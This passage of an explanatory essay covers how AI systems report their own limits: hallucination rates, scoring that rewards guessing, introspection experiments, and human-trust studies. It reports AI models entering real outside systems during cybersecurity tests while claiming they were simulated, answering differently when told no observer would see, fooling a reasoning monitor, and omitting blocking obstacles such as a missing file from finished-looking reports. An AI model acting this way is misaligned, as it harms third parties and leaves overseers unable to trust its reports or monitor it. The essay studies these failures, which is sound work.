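The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments are now old, but leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it does not answer correctly.

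Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model gets right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the rest, or 59 questions. Another answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest, or 66 questions. The second model declines to answer far more often, but an answer from the first is more likely to be right (94 percent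 compared with 86).

The way developers score models may encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. They suggest telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, a model that is 95 percent sure then gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, and one that is 80 percent sure loses 1 point. This scoring would reward a model for using the confidence information it already has.

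### Reports of internal states

A model might report what is happening inside it, as well as how likely it is to be right. Such reports are hard to test, because a model trained on human writing about thoughts and feelings can produce a plausible report without examining its own internal state. Researchers need independent evidence of that state to check the report.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether models can detect deliberate changes to their internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Nothing in the text revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, and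 rarely reported an injection when there was none.

In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's pattern to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own. This suggests that the model's report drew on its internal activity, but it also shows such reports can be manipulated.

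Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) later reported similar but fragile abilities in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. The model also named an injected concept about 20 percent of the time, but did badly when they changed the task slightly. It could judge how strong the injection was with up to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance.

These results are evidence that models have some access to their own processing, but a detector that misses four events in five is a poor safeguard. The experiments also used artificial states, so they do not show that a model would report the influences that matter to its users, such as a preference for finishing a task.

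### Models that misread their surroundings

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The models had to notice that this description was wrong, and they mostly failed to act on the signs.

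Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said about them.

One experiment gave a reason for the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs the model had seen during the test, one at a time and without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely than the original to read them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing the task, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had discounted their lookouts' reports.

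The researchers also reran the model from points in the original test, with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, which Anthropic used for internal research, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most repeated runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system but assumed that the exercise covered that system.

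Asking the models about the incidents afterwards was not a reliable check. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its response. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have accepted the model's false account that its surroundings were simulated.

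Anthropic reports that this kind of biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models. When it tested two of them in a simulated copy of the situation, they took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show what they would do in real surroundings. Better instructions and a properly isolated network would have prevented the original incidents, but an operator also needs protection when someone has set up the system wrongly.

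### Obstacles that models leave out

A machine can also run into a problem and not report it. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

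Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the August file is missing. If the agent returns a total for the other eleven months without comment, the user will probably take it for the whole year. An error message would have stopped her, but a report that looks finished gives her no reason to check. Instructions alone reduced these omissions, so the models evidently had enough information to report many of the obstacles. The problem was at least partly in what they reported, which is easier to correct than a failure to detect the obstacle.

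### How reports of limits affect trust

Conlon and colleagues tested how self-confidence reports affected 155 people, who could drive the robot across the grid by hand or let it drive itself. Some people saw reports the program had calculated, and others saw randomly chosen phrases. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

People failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, though they also abandoned more tasks. They drove the robot themselves more when it reported low confidence and let it drive itself more when it reported high confidence. Their ratings of its reliability and capability rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. These ratings were about a standard deviation higher for a robot that drove well than for one that drove partly at random.

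Israelsen and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which 255 people decided whether to authorise doughnut deliveries. Those who saw scores for both expected outcome and solver quality did significantly better than the other groups, and trusted the planner slightly more. In both experiments, the reports improved people's decisions much more clearly than they raised trust.

In the example of the 1,000 cases, accurate flags should raise a user's trust to 98 percent for unflagged answers and lower it to 47 percent for flagged ones, while leaving average trust at 90 percent.

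People also follow inaccurate reports. In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to adjust their control of the robot to match the confidence it stated, even when this was random. A machine that reports its limits inaccurately could therefore do more harm than one that doesn't report them, because its users may stop looking for other signs of trouble.

How far people should rely on a machine's report of its limits depends on which ability produced it. Fault monitoring deserves the most confidence, if the checks are independent and engineers have tested them on likely faults. Estimates of the chance of being right are already good enough to guide what people check in some tasks, but they need testing for each model and use. Detecting unfamiliar conditions works in simulations but is much less certain outside them. Language models' accounts of their own internal states are still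 too unreliable to depend on when a mistake would be serious.
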